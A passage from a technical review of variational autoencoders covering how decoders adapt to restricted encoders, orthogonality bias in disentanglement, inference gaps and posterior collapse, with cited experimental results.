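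The proof assumes a "polarised regime", in which the encoder represents each latent either precisely (active) or as pure noise that the decoder ignores (passive). In the paper's experiments, the resulting simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training. However, *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) describes a third, mixed kind of latent that is active for some inputs and passive for others.

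If the diagonal covariance causes the alignment, a full covariance matrix should remove it. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known position, size and orientation. They used a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term in the objective by a constant β. They scored disentanglement from 0 to 1 by how well single latents matched single factors, and also measured how far the decoder was from orthogonal.

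| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement (higher is better) | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without injected noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With a full covariance matrix, the decoder is nearly as far from orthogonal as a random one. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) later made the same comparison with ten latents, averaging over five runs, and found that disentanglement rose with β for diagonal covariances but not for full ones. So the alignment comes from the restriction on q. The alignment can be weak, though. On images of handwritten digits, the ordinary VAE's distance from orthogonal was 1.59, compared with 2.11 for a random decoder.

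### Two conditions with the same symptoms

A nonlinear decoder can change more than the orientation of its latents. In an example from Yacoby and colleagues, the latent z has a standard normal prior and the decoder is f(z) = |z|, so x is |z| plus a little noise. An observation of 1 could have come from a z near 1 or near −1, with equal probability. A single Gaussian cannot fit both peaks well, and the best one covers only one of them. This leaves a gap of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whenever the peaks are far apart.

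An equivalent model avoids this by having its decoder send each percentile of z to the same percentile of |z|. The median of z, which is 0, goes to 0.67, and a z of 1 goes to 1.41. The outputs have the same distribution as |z|, so p(x) is identical. But this decoder's output always increases with z, so each output comes from only one z and the posterior has a single peak.

Yacoby and colleagues started training from random parameters and from the true decoder, and in both cases it produced a model with single-peaked posteriors. The model still fit the data well, so a check of data fit would not reveal this.

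The second illustration compares three decoders with the same uniform prior on z, noise and p(x). In Variant 1, low and high values of z produce the same observations, so many posteriors have several peaks. Variant 2 groups the values of z that produce similar observations into one region, which makes the posteriors much closer to Gaussian. Variant 3's posteriors are even more complicated than Variant 1's. With a single-peaked q, the bound is highest for Variant 2, even if Variant 1 generated the data.

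Yacoby and colleagues compare z to a patient's underlying condition and x to the symptoms. In Variant 1, two different conditions cause the same symptoms. In Variant 2, all patients with those symptoms have nearly the same latent value, so nobody can use the model to study how conditions relate to symptoms.

A doctor couldn't use either model to determine which of the two conditions a patient has, because the symptoms don't distinguish them. But exact inference in Variant 1 would show both possibilities, so the doctor would know that another test is needed. In Variant 2, even exact inference identifies only one region of the latent space, so the doctor would see no sign of the second possibility.

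Yacoby and colleagues consider the case where the true model's posteriors are hard to approximate, as in their cases of bad fit, but another available decoder fits well and has simpler posteriors. They conjecture that a VAE will then fit the data well but learn the wrong latents. They recommend treating the choice of a mean-field Gaussian q as an assumption that the true decoder is not two-to-one. A more flexible q would weaken the pull towards Variant 2 but would not create a pull towards Variant 1, so which variant training found would be largely a matter of chance.

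### When the preference finds the true factors

The same pull can be useful. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, argue that it explains why VAEs often recover meaningful factors although the likelihood alone cannot. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The latents are independent under a fixed prior with a smooth, log-concave density, such as a Gaussian.
- There are as many latents as observed quantities, and the decoder's mean is a smooth, invertible function.
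- The observation noise is Gaussian, equally large in every direction and very small.
- q is a mean-field Gaussian, and the encoder can find the best one for every x.

Under these conditions, the ELBO approaches log p(x) minus a penalty:

penalty = sum of ln(length of each Jacobian column) − ln |determinant of the Jacobian|

This is the logarithm of the ratio in Rolínek and colleagues' argument, the product of the column lengths divided by the volume the columns span. It is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. Reizinger and colleagues can conclude that training recovers the true factors only if they also assume that the true decoder has orthogonal columns everywhere. They connect this assumption to independent mechanism analysis, which proposes that each factor should influence the observations in its own separate way.

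The two-cause example meets all the theorem's conditions except that its noise is not very small. The penalty is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, for the true causes and zero for the rotated latents. The exact gap for the true causes approaches the predicted value as the noise shrinks, rising from 0.131 at a noise variance of 0.25 to 0.218 at 0.01. The theorem therefore holds here and correctly predicts that training will lead to the wrong latents. The further assumption fails because the true columns are not orthogonal.

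If we change the columns to (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the assumption holds. The gap is now zero for the true causes and 0.101 after a 45-degree rotation, so the bound identifies the true causes, up to their order and signs, which the likelihood alone could not do. But if the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gap is zero for every rotation, and the bound can't distinguish them either. In the Gaussian case, orthogonal effects are therefore enough only if they also differ in strength.

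Experiments by Reizinger and colleagues are consistent with this. They generated data with three-dimensional maps that preserve angles, and recovery improved as they reduced the decoder's noise. Recovery got worse when they added a linear map that broke the orthogonality. On images of sprites, the learned latents had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. They had left out shape and rotation as potentially problematic. They chose this dataset because earlier work suggested it approximately satisfies the orthogonality assumption, and they suspect this choice explains their success. The images also have far more pixels than latents, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

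Researchers still disagree about whether the pull towards orthogonality helps or hinders. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) proves a similar result, that a diagonal Gaussian q leads to a decoder with approximately orthogonal Jacobian columns, and treats this as a severe restriction to remove with a more flexible posterior.

A separate question is whether orthogonality would determine the factors if the world satisfied it. Reizinger and colleagues had no general proof that it would, and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) still described the question as incompletely understood. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) now prove that, under orthogonality, the data determine independent factors up to their order and a rescaling of each one, provided that at most one factor is Gaussian and some further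 smoothness conditions hold. The limit on Gaussian factors excludes the case above in which the effects are equally strong.

They extend the result to dependent factors, provided that every combination of factor values is possible. Their example of a ball on a field shows why a condition like this is necessary. We can describe the ball's position by two perpendicular distances or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both systems have orthogonal columns, so orthogonality alone cannot distinguish them. But on a rectangular field, the largest distances from the centre are possible only towards the corners, so the condition rules out the second description.

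Simon and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that orthogonal influence is part of what makes something a meaningful concept. By that definition, the rotated latents in the two-cause example would qualify as concepts and the causes that generated the data would not. The definition is awkward for medicine. Suppose two diseases both cause fever, and neither lowers any measurement that the other raises. The inner product of their effects is then positive, so the effects are not orthogonal, yet they are still two diseases with different treatments. The assumption is more natural for a sprite's horizontal and vertical position.

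When the true effects are not orthogonal, the bound's preference for orthogonal effects can lead training away from them, even if the likelihood contains enough information to find them. Stühmer and colleagues showed this with three independent latents and two observed quantities. They gave the latents a heavy-tailed distribution, so that rotating them changes p(x). To rule out other explanations, they started at the true decoder, optimised q separately for each data point and accepted only steps that raised the bound. The learned directions still moved closer to right angles than the true ones. With β = 5, one component vanished and the other two became orthogonal. No decoder could have kept all three components and made them mutually orthogonal, because the observed space has only two dimensions.

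## What trained networks show about decoders adapting to their encoders

In most of the examples so far, we knew the true model and could see training move away from it. There is no known true decoder for photographs of clothing or handwritten digits, but adaptation would still have a measurable effect. A decoder that has adapted to the variational family it was trained with should have posteriors that this family represents unusually well.

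### How to test a trained decoder

The inference gap of a trained VAE is not enough to determine whether the decoder has adapted to the encoder. A gap of 3 nats could mean that the encoder approximates complicated posteriors well, or that the decoder has made the posteriors simple. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by freezing the decoder, which keeps the model posterior fixed while they try different inference methods.

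Cremer and colleagues estimated log p(x) with annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the prior to the model posterior and does not need the encoder. They also computed an importance-weighted bound from q and kept the higher estimate. They then discarded the encoder's output and optimized q separately for each image, starting from the prior and following the gradient until the bound stopped improving. This refitted bound separates the approximation gap from the amortization gap.

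To detect adaptation, they then refitted the same family to decoders that had trained with different families. One was the mean-field Gaussian. The other was a flexible family that passes Gaussian samples through a series of invertible neural-network transformations, with extra random variables added, so that it can represent posteriors with several peaks and dependence between latents. The data were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, reduced to one bit per colour channel). All the models had 50 latents.

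### Gaussian training produces nearly Gaussian posteriors

The table gives the results in nats per image. The two "shortfall" columns show how far the bound with the best q from each family falls below log p(x) on the same frozen decoder.

| Data | Family used in training | log p(x) | Shortfall of best Gaussian | Shortfall of best flexible q | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | −89.80 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
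| MNIST | Flexible | −88.94 | 24.60 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | −97.47 | 3.06 | 1.45 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | −97.41 | 35.05 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | −816.90 | 14.75 | 3.29 | 37.47 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | −820.56 | 41.06 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On MNIST, the best Gaussian falls 1.43 nats short on the decoder that trained with Gaussians and 24.6 nats short on the other. These two figures would be similar if the training family had no influence on the decoder. Missing one of two equal peaks creates a gap of 0.69 nats, so a gap of 24.6 nats is equivalent to missing one in each of about 35 independent latents.

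Fashion-MNIST is the clearest case. The two decoders fit the images almost equally well, differing by only 0.06 nats in log p(x), but a Gaussian describes the posteriors of one far better than those of the other. This is the same choice among equally good models as in the previous section, but in networks trained on real images.

Measuring each model only with its own family would hide the effect, because the two MNIST models would then have approximation gaps of 1.43 and 1.44, which could suggest that the choice of family hardly matters.

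The amortization gap is about as large as the approximation gap for the Gaussian model on MNIST, and it accounts for 37.47 of the 52.22 nats lost on CIFAR. Cremer and colleagues conclude that imperfect encoders are often the main source of inference error, partly because the decoder has already adapted in a way that removes much of the approximation gap. A small approximation gap in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that a Gaussian q was harmless.

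The comparison shows that the posteriors depend on the family used in training. It does not show that the flexible models' posteriors are closer to the truth, because these images have no true latents to check either set against.

### Conditions on the result

The contrast depends on how training starts. Cremer and colleagues used a method they call entropy annealing, which multiplies the term −log q(z|x) in the objective by a weight that rose from 0 to 1 over the first 400 epochs on the MNIST-type datasets. While the weight is near zero, the objective depends almost entirely on placing q where p(x,z) is high. The shape of the posterior around that point has almost no effect on the objective, so the decoder can develop complicated posteriors.

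Without annealing, the decoder trained with the flexible family also ended up with nearly Gaussian posteriors. The best Gaussian fell only 2.7 nats short on MNIST and 2.9 on Fashion-MNIST. A flexible family therefore allows complicated posteriors but does not produce them by itself. Annealing alone does not produce them either, because the Gaussian models in the table used it too. Training without annealing also lowered log p(x) on Fashion-MNIST by about 5 nats for both families.

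The samples are small, with 1,000 training images for each of the MNIST-type datasets and 100 for CIFAR, and the tables give no spread over repeated training runs. The search for the best Gaussian might also stop too early on a complicated posterior, which would make the 24.6 figure too high. But the pattern recurred in new models trained with larger encoders, where the best Gaussian fell short by 1.46 and 19.7 nats on the two MNIST decoders, and by 3.65 and 33.5 on the two Fashion-MNIST decoders.

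A more capable decoder should adapt to its encoder more easily, since it can represent more models that fit the data equally well. Cremer and colleagues trained MNIST decoders with 0, 2 and 4 hidden layers and found approximation gaps of 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats, which agrees with this prediction. But log p(x) also rose, from −100.52 to −84.78 and then −82.19, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of a better fit. Most of the reduction in the gap came with the first two layers, which also improved the fit most.

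### A quadratic relation learned as a mostly linear one

*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) gives a toy example in which the right answer is known, so it can show what a decoder loses by adapting, which experiments on real images can't. The latent z has a standard normal prior, and x is z² plus Gaussian noise. As with the |z| decoder in the previous section, large observations have posteriors with two peaks. For observations near zero, the posterior has one central mass but is still not Gaussian, so a Gaussian encoder is wrong for every x.

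The decoder is a cubic polynomial in z, so it can represent the true function, z², exactly. With a Gaussian encoder, however, it learns a mostly linear function instead. Premkumar and Lucioni explain that a linear decoder has an exactly Gaussian posterior. They use the example to motivate a more expressive encoder, a diffusion model trained in alternation with the decoder.

A short calculation shows why the result is only *mostly* linear. When the noise is very small, the true decoder again has a gap of about 0.69 nats. A straight line with the right mean and variance would remove that gap but lose about 0.98 nats of fit, because it would put roughly a quarter of its probability below zero, and z² is never negative. The bound would therefore be lower for a purely linear decoder than for the true one.

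A cubic can do better than either. The curve 0.46 + 0.88z + 0.56z² + 0.09z³ is nearly flat for z below −1 and rises steadily above that. It matches the corresponding percentiles of z² at z = −1, 0, 1 and 2, so its outputs have nearly the right distribution, and each large observation comes from only one z. A decoder like this keeps most of the fit and loses the second peak. Anyone interpreting it would conclude that x increases with z, when x depends only on how far z is from zero.

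### Encoders with too little capacity

In all these comparisons, the variational family limited inference. In theory, the amortization gap affects the decoder in the same way, but the evidence that decoders adapt to it is weaker.

A clean test would be to train one decoder with a small encoder and another with a large one, freeze both decoders, then fit the same small encoder to each. If decoders adapt to encoder capacity, the small encoder should do better on the decoder trained with a small encoder.

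In a related experiment, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST with a two-layer encoder, froze the decoder, and fitted new encoders with no hidden layers. With a Gaussian q, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. Adding invertible transformations to q reduced it to 12.86, while the approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.43. Because the decoder was frozen, all of this improvement came from inference. The transformations helped mainly by adding capacity to a weak encoder, although people usually add them to represent complicated posteriors. The experiment also shows how poorly a decoder can suit an encoder it did not train with. It doesn't show how much smaller the 43-nat gap would have been if the decoder had trained with one of the new encoders from the start.

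Results with larger encoders hint that decoders adapt to their encoders. On Fashion-MNIST with a Gaussian q, widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, raised log p(x) by 1.48 nats, and increased the approximation gap from 3.06 to 3.65 nats. Both increases would be expected under adaptation, because a decoder less constrained by its encoder can fit the data better and have more complex posteriors. On MNIST, log p(x) rose by only 0.19 nats and the approximation gap by only 0.03 nats.

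Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) provide stronger evidence in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*. They kept the Gaussian family and the decoder's design the same, but one of their training methods improved each q with ten gradient steps before using it to update the decoder, so the decoder no longer had to work with the encoder's raw output. After training, they refitted a Gaussian to each test image with 500 steps, so the figures below do not depend on the encoder's quality at test time. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters.

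| Test data | q during training | log p(x) | KL from refitted q to prior | Shortfall of refitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Encoder's output | −89.83 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Omniglot | Refined | −89.65 | 1.37 | 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Encoder's output | −1733.86 | 11.62 | 2.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Refined | −1710.15 | 26.05 | 8.24 |
| SVHN (greyscale) | Encoder's output | −2202.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
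| SVHN (greyscale) | Refined | −2074.43 | 45.28 | 4.83 |

On SVHN, refinement improved the fit by 128 nats. The decoder trained with the encoder's raw output had almost perfectly Gaussian posteriors, but only because its latents carried almost no information about the image. The decoder trained with refined q used its latents heavily, and its posteriors were harder to represent with a Gaussian. The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, but there was little difference on Omniglot.

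Shu and colleagues used a variant of this method and tracked how much the refinement steps added to the bound during training. The contribution grew on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, so the plain encoder fell further behind the refined inference as the decoder developed. This is what one would expect if the need to suit the encoder had limited the decoder.

Another possible explanation is that the decoder learns to ignore the latents early in training, when the encoder is poor, and never starts using them. Refinement would prevent this too. The SVHN result therefore shows that a weak encoder can shape the decoder, but not that the objective favours the poorer model, because training might have got stuck there.

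Newer work on amortization has not always separated better inference from changes to the generative model. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) add a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input. They first tested it on synthetic data with two latent and three observed variables, fixing the decoder to the true one. The ELBO rose from −7.83 to −6.36, and because the decoder was fixed, the whole gain came from better inference. Inference also improved on a direct measure, the distance between the encoder's mean and the posterior's peak relative to the posterior's spread, which fell from 1.44 to 0.56.

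Pollastro and colleagues let the decoder continue training alongside the new encoder on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot. The ELBO on held-out images rose on all three datasets, which they interpret as a tighter approximation to the posterior. That doesn't follow when the decoder is also training, because the same rise could come from a better fit to the data or from posteriors that became simpler. Distinguishing these explanations would require estimates of log p(x) and a refitted q for each image.

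Researchers also measure the amortization gap in sparse autoencoders, which describe a neural network's internal activity using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. The encoder outputs a list of coefficients for these features instead of a distribution. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the gap as how much worse the encoder's coefficients are than the best sparse ones. Like the frozen-decoder measurements, this gap measures the encoder's error for a given dictionary, so a small value would not show whether the dictionary had changed to suit the encoder.

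### Decoders with little or no room to adapt

Some applications fix the decoder before training the encoder. In *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems*, Srivastava, Hazra and Dubbaku (2026) infer physical parameters from measurements, for example in heat conduction. They train a neural network decoder on simulated data to imitate a physical simulation, then freeze it and train the encoder. They compare the encoder's answers with long runs of a sampling method. Freezing the decoder prevents the encoder's errors from altering the model but doesn't eliminate them. When the measurements only weakly constrained some combinations of parameters, an encoder trained with the usual KL objective was substantially less accurate than one trained with an alternative.

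Even an adjustable decoder can also have so little freedom that adaptation hardly matters. Rohleff and Schropp fitted a standard model of drug absorption and elimination to real data from 12 patients who had each taken one dose of theophylline, an asthma drug. The latent quantities for each patient are an absorption rate, an elimination rate and a volume. The equation linking them to blood concentrations is fixed, and training estimates only eight parameters for the population.

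With the best Gaussian approximations, the bound was a total of 0.06 nats below the log-likelihood, and the parameters that maximized it matched the maximum-likelihood estimates to three digits. The match was not exact because the gap still had a slope at the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the slope was too small to matter.

In a practical run with a neural encoder, the encoder's bound was 3.16 nats below the best Gaussian bound, a far larger error than that of the Gaussian family itself. Yet the inaccurate encoder did little damage to this model's fit. The log-likelihood was only 0.14 nats below its maximum, and noise in the training steps may explain part of that difference.

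### Restricting the encoder on purpose

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that the constraint a weak encoder places on the decoder can be useful. They treat the inference gap as a penalty on the log-likelihood, which a restricted encoder supplies automatically. Statisticians often add a penalty to maximum likelihood deliberately, accepting a worse fit to the training data in order to fit new data better.

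Two methods restrict encoders to be smooth, so that similar images receive similar posteriors. The first adds random noise to the encoder's input, while the decoder must still reconstruct the clean image. The best possible encoder then gives each image a compromise between the posteriors of nearby images, and with more noise the compromise includes more distant images. The second limits the size of the encoder's weights.

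They also derived that, for a fixed encoder and a decoder of unlimited capacity, the best output at a given z is an average of the training images, each weighted in proportion to the density that the encoder gives to z for that image. A smoother encoder sends more images to the same region, so the decoder averages over more of them. The decoder thus adapts to the encoder, and the averaging protects it from memorising individual images.

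Their experiments varied only the encoder and kept the decoder's design the same. The restricted models below add noise in half of the penalty term. All figures are for test images, and lower is better in both columns.

| Test data | Encoder | −log p(x) | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 86.93 | 8.54 |
| MNIST | Restricted | 86.46 | 6.34 |
| Omniglot | Ordinary | 110.32 | 12.03 |
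| Omniglot | Restricted | 109.31 | 12.56 |
| Caltech 101 Silhouettes | Ordinary | 109.14 | 28.90 |
| Caltech 101 Silhouettes | Restricted | 108.64 | 23.40 |

The fit to new images improved by 0.5 to 1 nat on all three datasets. The inference gap shrank on MNIST and Caltech but grew slightly on Omniglot, so more accurate inference can't fully explain the better fit.

Enlarging the encoder had the opposite effect. On MNIST, −log p(x) for test images rose from 86.93 to 87.43, and the inference gap widened from 8.54 to 11.32. Cremer and colleagues had also found that larger encoders overfit. On held-out Fashion-MNIST images, the bound was much lower for a model with a larger encoder than for one with a flexible q, although the two had similar log-likelihoods. According to Shu and colleagues, those experiments suggested that overfitting harms the inference but not the decoder, which their own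 MNIST result contradicts.

The benefit persisted when they trained with importance-weighted bounds, which make q effectively more flexible. They proved that the penalty weakens as the number of samples in the bound grows, but even with 64 samples, restricting the encoder improved −log p(x) on Omniglot from 107.31 to 106.02.

These results also depend on adaptation, because an encoder can regularise the decoder only by influencing it. But Shu and colleagues chose datasets small enough for ordinary training to overfit, and when they made the restriction too strong, the models underfitted. With more data, there is less overfitting to prevent, but the encoder's influence on the decoder does not weaken.

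## Posterior collapse, where the bound is exact and the latents are empty

In the SVHN experiment of the last section, one decoder had almost perfectly Gaussian posteriors only because it barely used its latents. Posterior collapse is the limit of that case. The decoder ignores z, so p(x|z) is the same for every z and an observation gives no evidence about the latent. By Bayes' rule, the posterior then equals the prior for every x, so an encoder that always outputs the prior matches the posterior exactly.

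Both parts of the inference gap disappear. The usual prior is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, so the mean-field family contains it, and even the smallest network can output a constant. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives* (2020) notes that collapse also reduces or removes the sampling noise in training, since the sampled latents no longer affect the reconstruction.

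Suppose we change the clinic's model so that everyone has a fever rate of 17%, with or without flu. The model still predicts fever in 17% of patients, but its posterior probability of flu given a fever is now the prior, 0.1. An encoder that always outputs 0.1 makes no error, so the bound for a feverish patient is log 0.17, or −1.77. The original model, with an encoder that output 0.3 instead of the correct 0.47, had a bound of −1.83. The bound is therefore higher for the model in which fever is unrelated to flu.

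With exact inference, both models would score −1.77, so the bound would favour neither. This suggests testing any case of collapse by asking whether the pressure towards it would remain if q always equalled the model posterior. If the pressure would disappear, training has changed the model to suit the inference method. Otherwise, the cause lies in the likelihood or the optimiser.

### Latents that cost more than they save

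In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) explain why maximizing the bound favors empty latents by treating the model as a code for sending data. An ideal code uses −log p nats to send a value of probability p. The sender draws z from q(z|x), sends it in −log p(z) nats, and then sends x in −log p(x|z) nats.

Sending z and then x given z wastes some capacity, because many values of z would have served. The sender can use a second message to choose among them. The receiver decodes x, computes q(z|x), and recovers the second message from the choice of z. This recovers −log q(z|x) nats on average, hence the name bits-back coding. The net code length is the negative ELBO, so an inexact q lengthens the code by the inference gap.

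For the feverish patient in the original model, sending z and x takes 2.44 nats and the second message recovers 0.61, which leaves 1.83. The collapsed model needs only 1.77. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) states that bits-back compression increases the bitrate by the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors.

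No code can use fewer nats on average than the entropy of the data. A decoder that models the data perfectly without z reaches this minimum, while any model that uses z and has an imperfect q exceeds it by at least the average gap. An autoregressive decoder predicts each word or pixel from the earlier ones, and with enough capacity it can represent any distribution without z. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a decoder should ignore its latents even if optimisation works perfectly, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attributed the collapse to difficulties in training.

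Real decoders have limited capacity, so ignoring z worsens the fit. Collapse still gives the higher bound if this loss is smaller than the gap that using z would create. The same comparison applies to each piece of information separately, so the bound favours leaving out of z anything the decoder can predict by itself.

Chen and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of an image the decoder could use. On MNIST, the average KL divergence from q to the prior was 13.3 nats when each pixel depended only on z and a small window of neighbouring pixels, and 25.9 nats when the decoder treated the pixels as independent given z. In colour photographs, the latents often lost part of the colour information, which neighbouring pixels predict well. They kept more of it when the decoder received only greyscale versions of those neighbours.

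This cause passes the test for adaptation. If q were exact, using z would cost nothing and the preference would vanish.

### Encoders that fall behind

A decoder can also learn to ignore its latents because the encoder is temporarily bad, even if a good encoder was possible. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) tracked this over the course of training in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*.

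At the start of training, both q and the model posterior are close to the prior. The decoder's gradient has the two parts described in the first section. The likelihood part makes the decoder start using z, which moves the model posterior away from the prior. The other part pulls the model posterior towards q, which is still near the prior because the encoder has not yet adapted to the change in the decoder. If this second part is stronger, the decoder goes back to ignoring z.

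He and colleagues observed this directly with synthetic ten-word sequences and a single latent, which let them calculate the mean of the model posterior numerically. Across the 500 sequences they followed, the model's posterior means spread out early in training while the encoder's means stayed near zero. Later the model's means returned to zero.

If lag causes the collapse, updating the encoder more often should prevent it. He et al. updated the encoder repeatedly, until the bound stopped improving, before each decoder update. They usually needed this only for the first five epochs, and they did not change the objective. The table shows averages over five runs, in nats per text or image. Lower values are better in the third and fourth columns.

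| Test data | Encoder training | −ELBO | −log p(x) | KL from q to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (text) | Ordinary | 329.1 | 329.0 | 0.0 |
| Yahoo (text) | Repeated updates | 329.8 | 328.2 | 5.6 |
| Yelp (text) | Ordinary | 358.5 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| Yelp (text) | Repeated updates | 357.9 | 356.9 | 3.4 |
| Omniglot | Ordinary | 89.67 | 89.41 | 1.51 |
| Omniglot | Repeated updates | 89.52 | 89.05 | 2.51 |

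On both text datasets, the latents were empty under ordinary training but carried information when the encoder was updated several times per decoder update. In single runs on Yelp, increasing the encoder updates per decoder update from 10 to 30 raised the KL divergence from 1.1 to 3.6 nats. Doubling or quadrupling the encoder's learning rate did not prevent collapse.

On Yelp and Omniglot, the models that used their latents more had a better fit and a better bound. Ordinary training had therefore missed a solution that scored better on its own objective. This agrees with the view of He and colleagues that collapse is a local optimum.

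On Yahoo, by contrast, using the latents improved the fit by 0.8 nats but worsened the bound by 0.7, because the gap grew from 0.1 to 1.6. The collapsed model therefore had the better bound although it fitted the text less well, as the coding argument predicts. He et al. also trained an autoregressive model with no latents, which reached 328.0 on Yahoo. A collapsed VAE could in principle match that figure with no gap, which would give it a better bound than either VAE in the table. These figures come from test texts, whereas training maximises the bound on the training texts, but they suggest that collapse on Yahoo is at least close to optimal for this objective.

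When the encoder lags, the model is also changing to suit the inference, since an exact q would remove the pull towards the prior. But in this case the decoder adapts to an early version of the encoder, and it can stay collapsed even after the encoder could have done better.

### When the likelihood itself empties a latent

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a latent can be empty even when inference is exact. They studied probabilistic PCA, in which the decoder is linear and adds Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² to every observed variable.

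Let λ be the data's variance along one principal component (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). If the latent's column points in this direction and has length w, the model's variance there is w² + σ². The likelihood is highest when this equals λ, so w² = λ − σ². But if λ is smaller than σ², the noise alone gives too much variance, and the best w is zero because any use of the latent would make the fit worse.

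A surviving latent has posterior variance σ²/λ, compared with 1 under the prior. The observation therefore provides

½ ln(λ/σ²)

nats of information about it. With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a noise variance fixed at 0.5, the results are:

| Data eigenvalue | Squared column length | Posterior variance | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
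| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns are orthogonal, so a mean-field Gaussian q is exact for all three latents. The third is empty because leaving it empty maximises the likelihood at this noise level, and better inference would not change it. If we raise the noise variance to 2, the second latent empties as well and the first carries only 0.35 nats.

Learning the noise variance helps prevent collapse. In one model with two latents, maximum likelihood sets the noise variance to 0.25, the variance the latents leave unexplained, and the latents carry 1.39 and 0.69 nats. An empty latent can also be the right result when the data vary in fewer directions than the model has latents, because the extra latents have nothing to represent.

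Lucas and colleagues proved that in this linear setting the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. A point where the columns are not orthogonal cannot be a maximum, because a small rotation raises the bound, as in the two-cause example. They conclude that collapse in linear models comes entirely from the probabilistic model.

They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, starting from different noise variances. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images.

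| Starting noise variance | Collapsed, noise fixed | Collapsed, noise learned | ELBO, noise learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | −1022 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | −1011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | −1025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | −1031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | −1039 |

When the noise variance is fixed, larger values lead to more collapse, as the linear theory predicts. If it is learned instead, its starting value should not matter in the linear model, but in these networks it affects both the collapse and the final bound. Lucas and colleagues suspect that local optima are the cause. Nearly half the latents collapsed in the model with the highest bound, so less collapse does not always mean a better model. All these networks were trained on the ELBO, so the experiment cannot show how much of their collapse comes from the likelihood alone.

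### A threshold for nonlinear models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the comparison of noise and eigenvalues to nonlinear networks with Gaussian noise. By their criterion, the whole latent space collapses when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data, which is 4 in the example above.

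They derive this by starting at the fully collapsed state and checking whether a small change to the encoder and decoder can raise the bound. Even if the networks are nonlinear, the first change to raise the bound as the noise falls is linear, so the threshold is the same as in probabilistic PCA. The KL divergence from q to the prior is positive below the threshold, falls to zero as the noise rises to the threshold, and stays at zero above it. Its slope changes suddenly at the threshold, and physicists call a non-smooth change like this a phase transition.

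Experiments matched the prediction. On synthetic Gaussian data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the latents emptied at a noise variance of about 1. On small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, they emptied near the predicted threshold of 23.78. Multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the noise variance by β. With the noise variance set to 1, a convolutional network trained on reduced Fashion-MNIST images collapsed near the predicted β of 22.15.

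However, the calculation covers only small changes around the collapsed state. Suppose an observation is 0 in 99% of cases and 6 in the other 1%, with the noise variance fixed at 1. The data variance is about 0.36, so no small change would improve the bound. Yet a decoder that outputs 6 when z exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise, has a bound about 0.08 nats higher than the collapsed model, even with a Gaussian q. A noise variance above the threshold therefore makes collapse stable, but collapse is not always the best solution.

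### Decoders that get stuck

Collapse can also be stable below the threshold if the decoder cannot make the small change that would help. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) proved this in *The Usual Suspects?* with a single latent and a dataset of two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The largest eigenvalue of the data covariance is 2. The best noise variance in the collapsed state is 1, which is below 2, so a linear decoder would escape.

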